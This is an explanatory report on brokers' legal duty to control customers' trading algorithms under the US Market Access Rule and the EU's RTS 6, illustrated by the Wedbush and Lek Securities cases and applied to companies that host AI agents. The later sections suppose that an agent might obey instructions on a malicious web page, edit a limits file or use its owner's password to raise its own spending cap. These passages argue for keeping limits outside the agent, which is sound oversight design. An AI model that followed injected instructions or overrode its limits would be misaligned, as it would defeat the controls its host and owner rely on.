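# Broker responsibility for customers' trading algorithms as a precedent for overseeing AI agents

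## How customers' algorithms reach an exchange and who answers for them

In securities markets, a broker is a licensed firm that sends orders to an exchange for itself or for customers. It has a legal duty to run its own automated checks on every order customers send through it, including orders from trading algorithms it has never seen. US brokers have had this duty since July 2011 under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. Firms in the European Union have had a similar duty since January 2018 under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, and RTS 6, the regulation that sets its detailed rules on algorithmic trading.

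The duty may also be a precedent for overseeing AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, sending messages or changing files, with little or no approval of each step. A host is a company whose systems other parties' AI agents use to act on the outside world. Its position resembles a broker's because actions it did not choose go out through its systems, often under its name.

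### The order's path

A trading algorithm is a program that decides some or all of an order's price, size and timing without a person approving each order. Suppose a hedge fund runs one on its own server, and it produces an order to buy 300 shares at $20. The fund cannot submit the order to an exchange in its own name, because US law reserves exchange membership for registered brokers. Instead, the order carries a broker's market participant identifier, the code by which an exchange recognises its members, and the exchange treats it as the broker's order. If there is a matching seller, the exchange executes the trade and sends back a report. The ability to send orders this way is called market access, and the broker that lends out its identifier takes on the immediate financial risk of every order sent under it.

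The SEC (2010) described two main routes for customers' orders in the release that adopted the rule. Under "direct market access", which is the less direct route despite its name, the order goes first to the broker's trading systems, which can check it before passing it on. Under sponsored access, the order skips the broker's systems and goes straight to the exchange, sometimes with the help of an outside technology firm, but still carries the broker's identifier. Naked access is sponsored access with no checks on orders before they reach the exchange. A broker offering it might not know what trading was happening under its identifier and would have no way to control it.

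Customers wanted the shorter route partly because every stop adds delay, and fast trading firms compete in milliseconds or less. Sponsored access could also help a fund keep its strategy confidential and pay less in commissions and exchange fees. Brokers and exchanges gained volume. EU law calls both routes direct electronic access, which means letting a client send orders to a venue under the broker's trading code.

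### Responsibility first, controls later

According to the SEC, a broker is "legally responsible for all trading activity that occurs under its MPID", or market participant identifier. This is true however the orders reach the exchange, whoever wrote the trading program, and even if no program was used.

This idea was not new in 2010. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, told the SEC during the consultation that it had long read its own rules as requiring member firms to control, monitor and supervise orders that customers entered through them. The SEC now required brokers to have working controls, with automated checks that act before an order leaves, but it too insisted that it was adding nothing to the list of trading rules they had to obey. It thought some brokers were doing nothing to prevent problems for which they were already fully answerable.

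One reason was speed, since order rates could exceed 1,000 a second by then. The SEC imagined a malfunctioning algorithm that keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, each order totaling $6,000. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Liability deters brokers by making them pay for errors, but it deters them much less when two minutes of error can commit a firm to more than it owns. At that point other people's money is also at risk, which is why the SEC cited the stability of the markets as well as the solvency of the broker.

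Another reason was that some brokers offering sponsored access relied on their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place. The SEC objected that these customers were in effect policing themselves, so it required the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with narrow exceptions.

The SEC also cited the crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards, to show how quickly prices could move across many securities at once. It did not blame naked access for the fall. The rule did not begin as a response to the crash, since the SEC had published its proposal on 26 January, more than three months earlier. The SEC could quantify the risk and had a record of smaller trading errors that, in its words, occurred "with some regularity".

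Several commenters accepted the need for checks but wanted someone other than the broker to run them. Exchanges were the obvious candidates because each one sees every order that arrives and could treat them all alike. The SEC agreed that exchange-run checks were useful and let brokers use them as part of their own arrangements, but it kept the duty on the broker in the first instance. The New York Stock Exchange argued that an exchange needs a specific party it can hold to its rules on each order, and that it would be impractical to work out the status of whoever was trading through the broker every time.

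In two harder cases, the SEC placed the duty on a licensed firm at the point of entry to the market, even where another firm knows the customer better. In the first, customers trade on alternative trading systems, which are private venues that brokers operate and that, unlike exchanges, may admit non-brokers directly. These customers' orders might never pass through another broker, so the SEC changed its draft rule to make the venue's operator run the checks. In the second, an order passes through a chain of brokers, one serving the customer and another holding the exchange membership. Commenters feared that each broker would have to repeat the same tests. The SEC replied that the rule applies to the broker with market access and does not require several layers of checks on one order.

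The SEC estimated that the rule covered about 1,375 brokers. It expected most of them to be close to compliance already, with higher costs for firms that relied on naked access. In its example, a broker that bought the technology from a vendor and had two connections to each of two venues would pay $96,000 a year. Commenters thought this was far too low. One put outside maintenance at more than $1 million a year, and another put suitable systems at more than $2 million.

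### The American and European rules compared

Paragraph (b) of the Market Access Rule requires a broker with market access to establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that business. Paragraph (c) sets the minimum these must cover. The financial controls must address orders that exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold or that look like mistakes. The regulatory controls must cover trading restrictions, who may use the systems, and the immediate delivery of trade reports to the broker's surveillance staff. Paragraph (d) requires the broker to keep control of these safeguards, and paragraph (e) requires regular review, at least once a year, with an annual certificate from the chief executive.

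These requirements apply to every order, whether a person typed it or a program generated it, and to the broker's own trading as well as its customers'. Some commenters called this scope excessive, arguing that naked access was the real worry. The SEC answered that a breached credit limit or a malfunctioning computer is a danger whenever a broker trades. The broad scope also means that nobody has to decide whether an order came from an algorithm before the checks apply, a practical benefit that the debate at the time largely missed.

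The European rules do depend on such distinctions. Article 17(1) of MiFID II binds investment firms that run trading algorithms, and Article 17(5) binds firms that give clients direct electronic access. The detail is in RTS 6, which began as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) and became Regulation 2017/589. Its first eighteen articles are based on Article 17(1) and cover an algorithm from testing and cautious release to monitoring and annual review. A separate chapter on client access is based on Article 17(5). It requires the access provider to apply the order checks, live monitoring and surveillance from the earlier articles to each client's order flow.

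RTS 6, however, requires investment firms to test their own algorithms, and its chapter on client access does not require the provider to test the client's. The provider must review the client's strategies, systems and controls before granting access, and then police the client's orders. On the point that matters most for hosts, the two regimes are therefore more alike than their lengths suggest. Both focus on the orders a customer's program sends, and neither requires the broker to have built the program or to understand its code.

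The European Commission started from the same premise as the SEC. It wrote in a recital to RTS 6 (an explanatory clause ahead of the binding articles) that an access provider should remain responsible for trading that clients carry out under its trading code, and that this responsibility is the main factor in designing the controls. It added in another recital that a provider should comply even if it runs no algorithms itself, because its clients may.

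| | Market Access Rule (US) | MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Brokers with market access, including operators of alternative trading systems that admit non-brokers | Investment firms that run algorithms (17(1)); firms that give clients direct electronic access (17(5)) |
| Which orders | All, from people or programs | The firm's algorithmic trading (17(1)); the order flow of each access client (17(5)) |
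| Testing of algorithms | No specific requirement | Required for the firm's own algorithms |
| Kill function by name | No | Yes, in Article 12 of RTS 6 |
| Adoption | November 2010 | 19 July 2016 (RTS 6) |
| Start | Effective 14 January 2011; compliance date in the release 14 July 2011 | 3 January 2018 |

The row on the kill function shows that only the European regime requires one, although both regimes are often said to. A kill function is an emergency means of cancelling some or all unexecuted orders at once. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires it and extends it to clients' orders. Paragraphs (b) to (e) of the American rule don't require it, but they do require the broker to block bad orders before they reach the exchange. The broker can also lower a customer's limit during the day to block the next order, but this doesn't cancel orders already waiting at the exchange. A tool for cancelling those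 has to come from outside the text of the rule, for instance from the exchanges or from practice that FINRA encourages.

Under the European rules, Article 12 is in the part of RTS 6 on firms that run algorithms, and it is not among the controls that RTS 6 lists for an access provider to apply to its clients. A provider with no algorithms of its own must still have systems that can cancel orders that breach its risk thresholds and stop a client's order flow altogether, which has much the same effect.

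### Changes under way in 2025 and 2026

Recent regulatory work has mostly concerned peripheral parts of the duty. In the US, the SEC proposed on 11 June 2026 to rescind Rule 611, which aims to stop venues from executing trades at prices worse than those on display elsewhere. The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) makes an exception for brokers that forward orders between venues purely to comply with Rule 611 or the corresponding plan for listed options. These brokers need to apply only the checks for erroneous orders, because another broker has just put the orders through the full set. Rescinding Rule 611 would remove the basis for the exception for shares but not for listed options, which the proposal does not touch. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the texts due for conforming amendments. Nothing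 in its account suggests that the SEC means to loosen the broker's main duty.

Manta and Marinai's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a briefing for firms and national regulators on 26 February 2026. The briefing draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, the automated checks that can refuse an order before it reaches the exchange. It is guidance and cannot amend RTS 6. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that, under the briefing, a firm that uses a third party's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance, and comments that the industry had long understood this. That statement concerns algorithms a firm buys, not those its clients bring, but a firm is not excused in either case because someone else wrote the algorithm.

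The UK kept RTS 6 in domestic law after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reviewed the controls of firms that trade with their own money and published the results on 21 August 2025, stressing that it was making no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. The next steps for wholesale market reform in the FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026) concerned share-price data and equity market structure. The consultation that followed in July covered post-trade transparency, among other topics, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026). Meanwhile, the FCA has continued to find faults under the existing rules. It told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures led to unnoticed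 gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions, according to Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (2026).

### The example host

The example host is an invented company that runs 10,000 customers' agents, which can buy goods, send email and change files. The customers chose the agents and wrote their instructions, and the company supplies the machines and the connections.

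The forms of market access carry over fairly well to AI agents. When an agent sends an email through the company's mail server, the company could stop the message there, much as a broker can stop an order under direct market access. If the company instead gives the agent a payment card in the company's name and the agent pays a shop directly, the arrangement is closer to sponsored access, because the shop sees the company's card but the company may see the purchase only afterwards. If nobody has set a limit on the card, the arrangement has about as few controls as the "naked access" that the SEC abolished.

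The SEC could put its checks at the broker because the law already required every exchange order to go through one. No similar rule governs access to shops and mail servers, so a customer who dislikes the example host's checks can run the same agent on a computer at home. This weakens the case for making hosts control agents they did not build, as brokers must control their customers' algorithms. It does not settle the question, because a host may still be the only party able to stop 10,000 agents at once. A broker's first duty is to know whom it is giving access to the exchange.

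## Vetting customers and keeping control of the limits

A broker has to decide which customers may trade under its identifier before it accepts their orders, and it then has to keep control of the limits on their trading. Two American brokers, Wedbush Securities and Lek Securities, failed at both tasks, and their failures show what each task involves.

### Who may connect

Paragraph (c)(2)(iii) of the Market Access Rule requires a broker to restrict access to its trading systems to persons and accounts it has approved in advance. The SEC expected brokers to vet the individuals who would use the systems, both at the broker and at the customer, to keep the equipment physically secure, and to check users' identities reliably. It hoped to keep out untrained staff who might mistype an order as well as people with bad intentions. The rule doesn't separately require brokers to approve programs,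 so a trading algorithm gets access through the approved person or account that runs it.

The European rules are more specific about what the broker must find out. Article 22 of RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires the broker to carry out a due diligence assessment of a client before granting access. The broker must look into the client's ownership and governance, planned strategies, expected trading volume, past trading and ability to pay what it will owe. It must also examine the client's systems and controls, find out who at the client deals with errors, and check the client's disciplinary history where a record exists. If the client uses another company's trading software, the broker must make sure the software has pre-trade controls equivalent to those in RTS 6.

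Most of these answers can go out of date, so Article 23 requires the provider to reassess its clients' systems and controls every year, concentrating on the riskier ones. The provider must consider changes in a client's trading, staff, ownership, bank accounts, regulatory status and finances. It must also review its own vetting process every year.

Some clients pass their access on to clients of their own, which RTS 6 calls sub-delegation. Before allowing this, the provider must make sure that the client vets those further clients to a standard at least equivalent to that in Article 22. Article 21 requires the provider to give a unique code to each client and to that client's trading desks and traders. The provider must also be able to tell the further clients' order flows apart, but it does not need to know who they are. It can therefore trace a problem to a particular order flow, but it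 depends on the client to identify who is behind it.

The American rule has no such allowance for anonymity and requires the broker to approve the people and accounts itself, with a narrow exception for customers that are also brokers.

### Who may change the limits

Paragraph (d) of the Market Access Rule puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC explained that the broker's staff must be able to watch the controls working in real time and must be the only people able to adjust them. If a customer reaches its credit limit mid-morning, only the broker can decide to raise it.

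The broker may buy the controls from a technology vendor, another broker or an exchange, and may let the supplier run them on its own premises and maintain them. The supplier may also change a setting if the broker gives a specific instruction each time. But the supplier must be independent of the customer. The SEC said it would judge independence by substance, so a company with close business ties to the customer could fail the test even if the two had no common ownership. The broker must also investigate whether the technology works and cannot rely only on the supplier's assurances, even if the supplier is an exchange.

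The SEC's draft rule required brokers to keep exclusive control of their checks and limits, without exception. Commenters pointed out that, in a chain of brokers, the one with the exchange membership may know least about the person trading, since it may see only a pooled account of many people's trades. The final rule therefore lets a broker hand over control of specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. That customer must be able to run the checks more effectively because it has better access to the person behind the trades and to information about their trading. The SEC's examples included assessing that person's finances and objectives, blocking securities they aren't allowed to trade, and watching their account for manipulation. The exception covers only regulatory checks, so the broker must keep control of credit limits and the filters for erroneous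 orders.

A broker that uses the exception must first investigate whether the other firm can do the work and is better placed to do it. The two firms must then sign a contract that names the checks being handed over. The broker must keep reviewing the other firm's performance and end the arrangement if necessary. It may not rely on the other firm's statement that suitable controls exist. Under paragraph (d)(2), the broker remains responsible for everything it hands over.

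Article 20 of RTS 6 sets much the same rule. The access provider may use its own controls, a vendor's or the trading venue's, but the European Commission made the provider "solely entitled" to set or modify their limits. Every client order must pass through the controls, which must be separate from any the client runs and as strict for sponsored access as for orders that go through the provider's systems. The chapter on client access has no equivalent of the American exception.

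### Objections to exclusive control

Some commenters objected to the delay that controls could cause. One warned the SEC that a risk system independent of the customer might add enough delay to destroy the business model of some arrangements used by brokers and options traders. Another feared that customers would face slower checks than a broker's own traders, giving those traders an advantage. The SEC replied that the dangers were too great to let a customer or anyone else hold the controls. It also considered two predictions about how delay would affect the number of brokers. One implied an increase and the other a decrease, and the SEC thought the effects might cancel out in the long run. This left the complaint about speed unresolved, because delay can cost a fast trader money however many brokers there are.

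The SEC accepted that some firms would pay the million-dollar sums that commenters had quoted, but defended its own much lower figures as industry-wide averages. Industry sources had told it that many smaller brokers would need only two or three days of programming by a vendor. It also estimated that lawyers and compliance managers would spend an average of 15 hours per broker negotiating contracts under the new exception. That average included the many brokers that would never sign one.

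One objection was that customers understand their own strategies best. Two commenters wanted brokers to be free to use risk systems developed by customers or their affiliates, and one of them argued that these could be as effective as any other. Another commenter proposed that a broker could buy a customer's system, disable the customer's control over it, and use it to monitor that customer. The SEC agreed that some customers had sophisticated and effective tools, but it did not let brokers rely on technology that a customer had designed or built, which it saw as another form of self-policing. A customer's expertise does not remove this problem, since whoever built a filter is also most likely to know how to get around it.

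The SEC did accept one version of the argument. A commenter explained that sophisticated customers often have systems for lowering their own credit or order-size limits, or for putting extra restrictions on a particular trader. The SEC confirmed that customers could have stricter controls than the broker's, as long as the broker did not rely on them. Customers still cannot replace or raise the broker's own limits.

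### Wedbush and the settings customers could change

Wedbush, a Los Angeles firm, was one of the five largest brokers on NASDAQ by trading volume and had offered sponsored access since 2004. The SEC's (2014) settled order against the firm covers the period from July 2011, when the Market Access Rule took effect, to January 2013. In that period Wedbush had about 50 sponsored customers, who traded an average of 10 billion shares a month. Several of them had hundreds or thousands of traders each. When the SEC (2014) first brought charges in June, it put the monthly average at 30 billion shares, but the settled order of November put it at 10 billion.

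Wedbush had plenty of warning. In 2009 and 2010, two of its customers passed their access to a Latvian trader, who used it in a scheme that involved breaking into other people's brokerage accounts and manipulating prices. Jeffrey Bell, who headed the division that ran the business, wrote in a 2009 letter to the SEC that sponsoring customers who were not brokers required "the highest level of due diligence, oversight and controls". SEC examiners wrote to him in May 2011 about weak controls. Nine days before the rule took effect, they met him and a colleague, Christina Fillhart, and raised the need to identify the traders behind the firm's largest sponsored customer that was not a broker.

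About 80% of the sponsored customers used trading platforms that Wedbush did not run, which they either owned or leased from a technology company. The limits were settings inside these platforms, and customers could change them or switch some of them off. Wedbush staff could view the settings but had no contract with the companies that supplied the platforms.

Shortly before the rule took effect, Wedbush obtained emails from many of those suppliers stating that the settings were under its direct and exclusive control. The emails repeated the rule's wording, but nothing about the settings had changed. New customers were also supposed to demonstrate their settings to Wedbush. The SEC treated this as evidence against the firm, because a broker with exclusive control would not need its customers to show it the limits. In June 2012 the suppliers gave the demonstrations instead, by sending test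 orders, which did not show the settings in force for any particular customer. Wedbush kept no record of the settings, so it could not tell whether anyone had changed them later.

One customer, for example, sent intermarket sweep orders without Wedbush's authorisation. Such an order may trade at one exchange's price only if the broker sends orders at the same time to take any better prices elsewhere. The platform supplier had told Wedbush that the customer couldn't use them. In April 2011 an exchange told Fillhart that the customer was sending them through a route that the customer and the supplier had opened. She told the supplier to close it. In November she learned that the customer had opened such a route again.

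Wedbush also tried to use the exception for registered brokers. It signed agreements with other brokers on a standard form that named no controls and confused which firm was handing responsibility to which. It did not investigate whether the other firms could do the work. Some of them were customers trading with their own money, so Wedbush was often relying on a firm to monitor itself.

Wedbush's vetting was also poor. It ran background checks on each customer's principals but not on the traders, whom customers could add without asking permission. The one-page form for new traders had an approval section, but nobody completed it. From September 2011, staff occasionally checked traders' names against US sanctions lists, but only after the traders had access. If a customer disabled a trader for suspicious trading, Wedbush had no way to stop that person from returning under a new ID, through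 the same customer or a different one.

The business was the most profitable part of Wedbush's parent company. Bell received a $310,000 bonus on top of a $344,000 salary, and Fillhart received $105,000 on top of $150,000. Both bonuses depended partly on their division's profits, which depended largely on how much the sponsored customers traded. Bell and Fillhart were also mainly responsible for writing the controls, and could adopt or revise them without approval from the firm's president or its compliance chiefs. In late 2011 they and another senior officer discussed the risks of a customer with thousands of essentially anonymous foreign traders. They agreed to take on no more customers like it but kept this one until October 2012.

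Wedbush admitted the facts in an annex to the order, acknowledged that it had broken the law, and paid a penalty of about $2.4 million. The bonuses gave the people who could have shut out a lucrative customer a personal reason not to, though the order doesn't show that the bonuses caused the failures.

### Lek Securities and the limit the broker loosened

Lek Securities was a smaller New York broker whose founder, Samuel Lek, was both chief executive and chief compliance officer. Its customer Avalon was a trading firm whose traders were mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia. They used sub-accounts within Avalon's single account, which can leave a broker unsure who is trading.

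Lek Securities' vetting of Avalon failed at the start. According to Nasdaq BX's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2019), which records the exchange's findings against Lek Securities and its founder, Avalon's traders had previously used another broker, Genesis Securities. In September 2010, during investigations by regulators and exchanges, Genesis parted with Sergey Pustelnik, the representative who handled their account, and closed it. Pustelnik took the traders to Lek Securities the next month. Lek Securities then hired his brother-in-law, who had ties to Avalon, and an assistant whom Avalon had been paying. It hired Pustelnik himself in March 2011. The firm made no meaningful inquiry into these people or into Avalon's trading at Genesis. The SEC's *Complaint* of March 2017 alleged that Pustelnik also secretly helped to control Avalon, shared its profits, and received half the commissions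 it generated for Lek Securities.

Avalon's speciality was layering. A trader places orders on one side of the market that they don't intend to trade on, to create a false impression of demand or supply. When the price moves, the trader deals on the other side and cancels the false orders. In an example from the complaint, an Avalon trader who held 730 IBM shares in May 2013 placed 18 orders within two seconds to buy 1,800 more. The trader then sold the 730 shares for seven cents a share more than the best price on offer beforehand, a gain of about $51, and cancelled the rest of the buy orders. The SEC alleged that Avalon did this hundreds of thousands of times and made more than $21 million.

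In May 2012 a trader who wanted an account emailed Samuel Lek a description of the technique, including the use of hundreds of orders "to push stock price and then cancel them". Lek replied that regulators considered it manipulative and illegal, and that this concerned him although he disagreed with them. The trader's group soon opened sub-accounts with Avalon, a customer of Lek's firm, and reached the market through the firm that way. The complaint alleged that Lek learned this in September 2014 and did nothing to restrict them. The firm had no check that would recognise an earlier applicant's group when it arrived through a customer.

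Lek Securities introduced its first control against layering in February 2013. The control compared the number of a trader's buy orders with the number of sell orders and blocked further orders when the difference reached a threshold, initially 10. Lek later testified that this "virtually had the effect of shutting down" Avalon. Avalon asked for a threshold of 75, and within about a week the firm had raised it to 100. The firm had also told Avalon how the control worked. According to the complaint, traders could avoid it altogether by placing the false orders before the genuine one, the sequence described in the email Lek had received the previous May.

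This failure was different from Wedbush's. There is no suggestion that Avalon could change the threshold itself, so Lek Securities had the exclusive power to adjust this control and used it as the customer wished. Paragraph (d) determines who may change a limit, but it can't ensure that they have a good reason. That depends on the rule's more general requirement that controls be "reasonably designed" to manage risk.

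The motive was again commercial. The SEC alleged that from 2012 to 2016 no other customer brought Lek Securities more in commissions, fees and rebates than Avalon did. Investigations into Avalon's trading were expensive, but the broker passed much of the expense on to Avalon, obtaining between $300,000 and $400,000 for legal costs in 2013 alone, according to Nasdaq BX.

Lek Securities responded quickly only when an exchange threatened the firm's own access. On 23 July 2013 the exchange's surveillance detected 1,247 instances of suspected layering through the firm, and at about that time the exchange warned that it might cut the firm off. By 29 July it detected none, and it detected only 16 in the next twelve months. Nasdaq BX concluded that the firm could have prevented layering all along. The complaint suggests that the firm instead stopped sending Avalon's orders to that exchange and sent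 them to others. If so, the drop shows that the broker could control where the orders went, but not that it reduced the manipulation.

Lek and his firm argued in court that the trading could not count as market manipulation. The judge in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al* rejected the argument and let the case proceed. The SEC (2019) announced final judgments against both in October 2019. The firm agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and spend three years under an independent compliance monitor. Lek agreed to pay a $420,000 penalty and be barred from the industry, though he may reapply after ten years. Both admitted that Avalon's trading had broken securities law. They settled the exchange's case without admitting or denying its findings.

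### What the example host should ask

Before connecting a customer's agent, the example host needs to know who is responsible for it, what it is allowed to do and who can revoke its access.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding" as a way to establish who is behind an agent. This means authenticating the identity of a person or company, then linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to how licence plates and registries connect cars to drivers. The identity can be linked to an instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. This matters because two of the host's customers might run the same AI model for very different purposes, and the host would want to stop one without stopping the other.

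Identity binding does not require the agent to reveal its user's name to everyone it deals with. A shop might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while the host keeps the name in case of legal action. The European treatment of sub-delegation is similar, except that the broker itself may not know the name. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many online accounts lead only to a pseudonym and that people can strip identifying labels from digital content. The example host is fairly well placed to deal with these problems because the emails and file changes pass through its own systems, where it can keep a record that the agent cannot remove.

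Proposals known as "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks at banks, also address what an agent may do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) includes this among the tools for keeping someone accountable when software acts for them. Gong argues that once agents can make payments, a market needs to know who authorised an action and what mandate constrained it. For the example host, a mandate could be a short record of the agent's purpose and the accounts, folders and tools it may use. "Buys office supplies for a dental practice" is specific enough for the host to notice that 4,000 emails to strangers fall outside it. Chan and colleagues also propose certification, in which someone verifies claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its user has granted, and can later withdraw the certificate. These are still proposals, and they lack the record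 of cases that shows how the brokers' rules fail in practice.

The host should have a contact at the customer whom it can reach quickly and who can stop the agent. It also needs the power to cut the agent off without that person's agreement. Traders whose access was disabled at Wedbush could return under new IDs, so a host that removes an agent for misconduct should ban the person or company behind it. Otherwise the customer can open another account and connect the same agent within minutes. To enforce the ban, the host must link each agent to the identity of the person or company responsible for it.

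The Avalon case suggests that a host should ask whether another host has already removed the customer. Lek Securities could have investigated why Avalon's account at Genesis was closed. The example host would probably have to rely on the customer's own answer, unless hosts started sharing records of whom they had removed and why.

An annual review like the European one would also be too slow by itself. A trading firm takes time to change its staff or owners, whereas a customer can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon and keep the same login. It would make more sense for the host to repeat its checks whenever the agent gets a new model, new tools or a new purpose.

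The example host has 10,000 customers, while Wedbush had about 50 sponsored ones, so the host could not investigate each customer as thoroughly as Article 22 requires. It could instead match its checks to the risk, as the American standard of "reasonably designed" controls allows. It might require little more than a verified account for an agent that only tidies its owner's files. An agent that sends bulk email or spends other people's money would justify a more thorough investigation.

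### Keeping the host's limits out of reach

The host should enforce its limits outside the agent. An instruction such as "never spend more than $500 a day" is only part of the text the agent works from, and the agent may misread it or follow contrary instructions from a malicious web page. A limit stored in a file is no safer if the agent can edit the file. The payment system should refuse any purchase that would take the day's total above $500, regardless of what the agent has concluded.

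Customers should also be unable to change the limits. One reason is that the SEC objects to customers policing themselves. Another is that customers may give an agent their password so that it can do its work, and an agent that can use a settings page could then raise any limit that they can. This problem hardly arises with a trading algorithm that only produces orders.

Customers can still set a lower limit than the host's and, as with brokers, the lower of the two should apply. If the host allows an agent to spend $500 a day, the customer can reduce that to $50 but cannot raise it to $5,000.

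| Setting | What the customer may do | What the customer may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Choose a lower cap or a shorter list of shops | Exceed the host's cap |
| Email | Allow fewer messages or only named recipients | Raise the host's sending limit or unblock an address |
| Files | Hide folders or make them read-only | Open other customers' files or the host's settings |
| Human approval | Require it for more actions | Remove a step that the host requires |
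| Records and stopping | Stop the agent at any time | Turn off the host's records or its power to stop the agent |

A customer who has chosen a $50 cap may later want to return to $500. The host can allow this, but it should ask the customer to confirm the change through a sign-in that the agent does not have. Otherwise, the agent could raise the cap itself.

The case for fixed limits is weakest where only the customer can be harmed. The SEC was worried about losses that would spread to the broker and the markets, whereas an agent that deletes its owner's old photographs harms only the owner. The host could reasonably let customers decide what their agents may do in such cases, and keep its fixed limits for spending on the host's cards, messages to outsiders and access to shared systems.

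Customers will ask the host to raise its own limits, as Avalon asked Lek Securities. Some will have good reasons, such as a growing business's need to send more email. The decision should belong to someone whose pay does not depend on how much the customer uses the service, unlike at Wedbush. The host should also record the old limit, the new one, who asked and why. Article 21 of RTS 6 already requires access providers to record changes to their filters. If the record showed that a threshold went from 10 to 100 at the request of the customer it was restraining, the change would be hard to justify to an inspector.

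Resellers are a harder problem. Suppose one of the host's customers is a software company that offers agents to 3,000 small shops. It knows those shops far better than the host does, so it could check their identities and purposes more effectively. The SEC created its exception for this situation, but the exception applies only if the other firm is a registered broker, which has its own duties and can lose its licence. The software company has no comparable status. The host could still pay it to do the checking, provided that the host tested the results itself and kept the power to refuse any shop. Emailed assurances from the reseller, like the ones Wedbush collected, would not be enough.

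## Setting limits that block an order before it is sent

Exclusive control of a limit does little good if the limit is set at the wrong level. A broker must decide what to check about each order and set a limit for each check. The American and European rules cover the checks in some detail but leave the limits to the firm.

### What the two rules check

Under paragraph (c)(1)(i) of the Market Access Rule, a broker's financial controls must refuse orders that exceed its credit or capital thresholds. The credit threshold limits how much the broker might have to pay if a customer could not, and the capital threshold limits the total the broker can commit. Under paragraph (c)(1)(ii), the controls must also refuse orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates.

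The regulatory controls in paragraph (c)(2) block any order that fails a legal requirement it must meet before being sent, such as the rules on short sales. They also block orders for securities that the broker or the customer may not trade. Most of these checks need no numerical threshold, because they test a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a security is on the restricted list.

Article 15 of RTS 6, which also covers clients' orders, has a longer list.

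| What the check looks at | Market Access Rule | RTS 6, Article 15 | An order it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | Credit and capital thresholds | Market and credit risk limits | One that takes a customer with a $30 million limit to $30.1 million |
| Price | Price parameters | Price collars | An offer to sell at $2 when the market price is $20 |
| Size | Size parameters | Maximum value and maximum volume | 300,000 shares typed instead of 300 |
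| Repetition | Duplicate-order check | Throttle on repeated executions | The same order for the hundredth time in a second |
| Number of messages | Not listed | Maximum message limit | One more change to an order after thousands of others |
| Permission | Regulatory and restricted-security checks | Block on instruments a trader may not trade | A purchase of a stock the customer is barred from trading |

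The message limit counts changes and cancellations as well as new orders, so it can catch a runaway program that never completes a trade. The throttle counts how many times an algorithm has applied the same strategy. After a set number, the system switches itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

### The $720 million example

The SEC gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 a thousand times a second. In two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

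Suppose a customer's algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker has given this customer a credit limit of $30 million, the algorithm reaches it after five seconds and 5,000 orders, and the broker's system refuses everything after that. With a limit of $200 million, the algorithm would run for about 33 seconds. A limit on the size of each order would not help, because 300 shares is an ordinary order, and neither would a price check if $20 is the market price.

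The other controls would have very different effects, as these invented settings show.

| Control | Setting | Orders sent within two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $720 million |
| Maximum order value | $1 million an order | $720 million |
| Message limit that only holds back the excess | 100 messages a second | $72 million |
| Credit limit | $30 million | $30 million, reached in 5 seconds |
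| Throttle on repeated executions | Off after 100 repeats | $600,000, reached in a tenth of a second |

The credit limit works this quickly only if the broker counts each order as it leaves. Article 15(2) of RTS 6 requires firms to include every order in the calculation immediately after sending it. A broker that counted only completed trades could let an unlimited number of orders build up at the exchange while it waited for the first trade reports.

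How the broker adds up the orders also matters. Morgan Stanley, for example, kept three daily totals for each customer: the number of shares traded, the value of purchases minus sales, and the value of purchases plus sales. If a faulty algorithm alternately bought and sold the same number of shares, purchases minus sales would show only what it had lost, while the other two totals would show how much it had traded.

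### Choosing the numbers

The SEC expects a broker to base a customer's credit threshold on an investigation of the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, record its decision, and keep checking that the threshold is still appropriate. Article 20 of RTS 6 likewise requires the provider to base a client's limits on its initial vetting and later reviews of the client.

Article 15 adds factors about the firm itself, including its capital, risk tolerance, experience with algorithmic trading and reliance on outside vendors. The firm must also adjust its risk limits as prices and liquidity change. Liquidity is the ease of trading a security without moving its price, and it varies so much between stocks that a regulator could hardly prescribe one maximum order size. An order for 50,000 shares is trivial in Apple but would be most of a day's trading in many small companies. Firms therefore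 often compare an order with the stock's average daily trading volume.

Before a firm releases its own algorithm, Article 8 of RTS 6 requires it to set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of venues it uses. The European Commission wrote in a recital that these limits should be cautious. Article 8 does not cover clients' algorithms, but a broker could treat a new client the same way, starting with low limits and raising them as it learns how the client trades.

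A limit that is too loose never blocks an order, while one that is too tight blocks legitimate orders, and the customer may miss the price it wanted. Frequent false alarms also give staff a reason to raise the limit or routinely override it.

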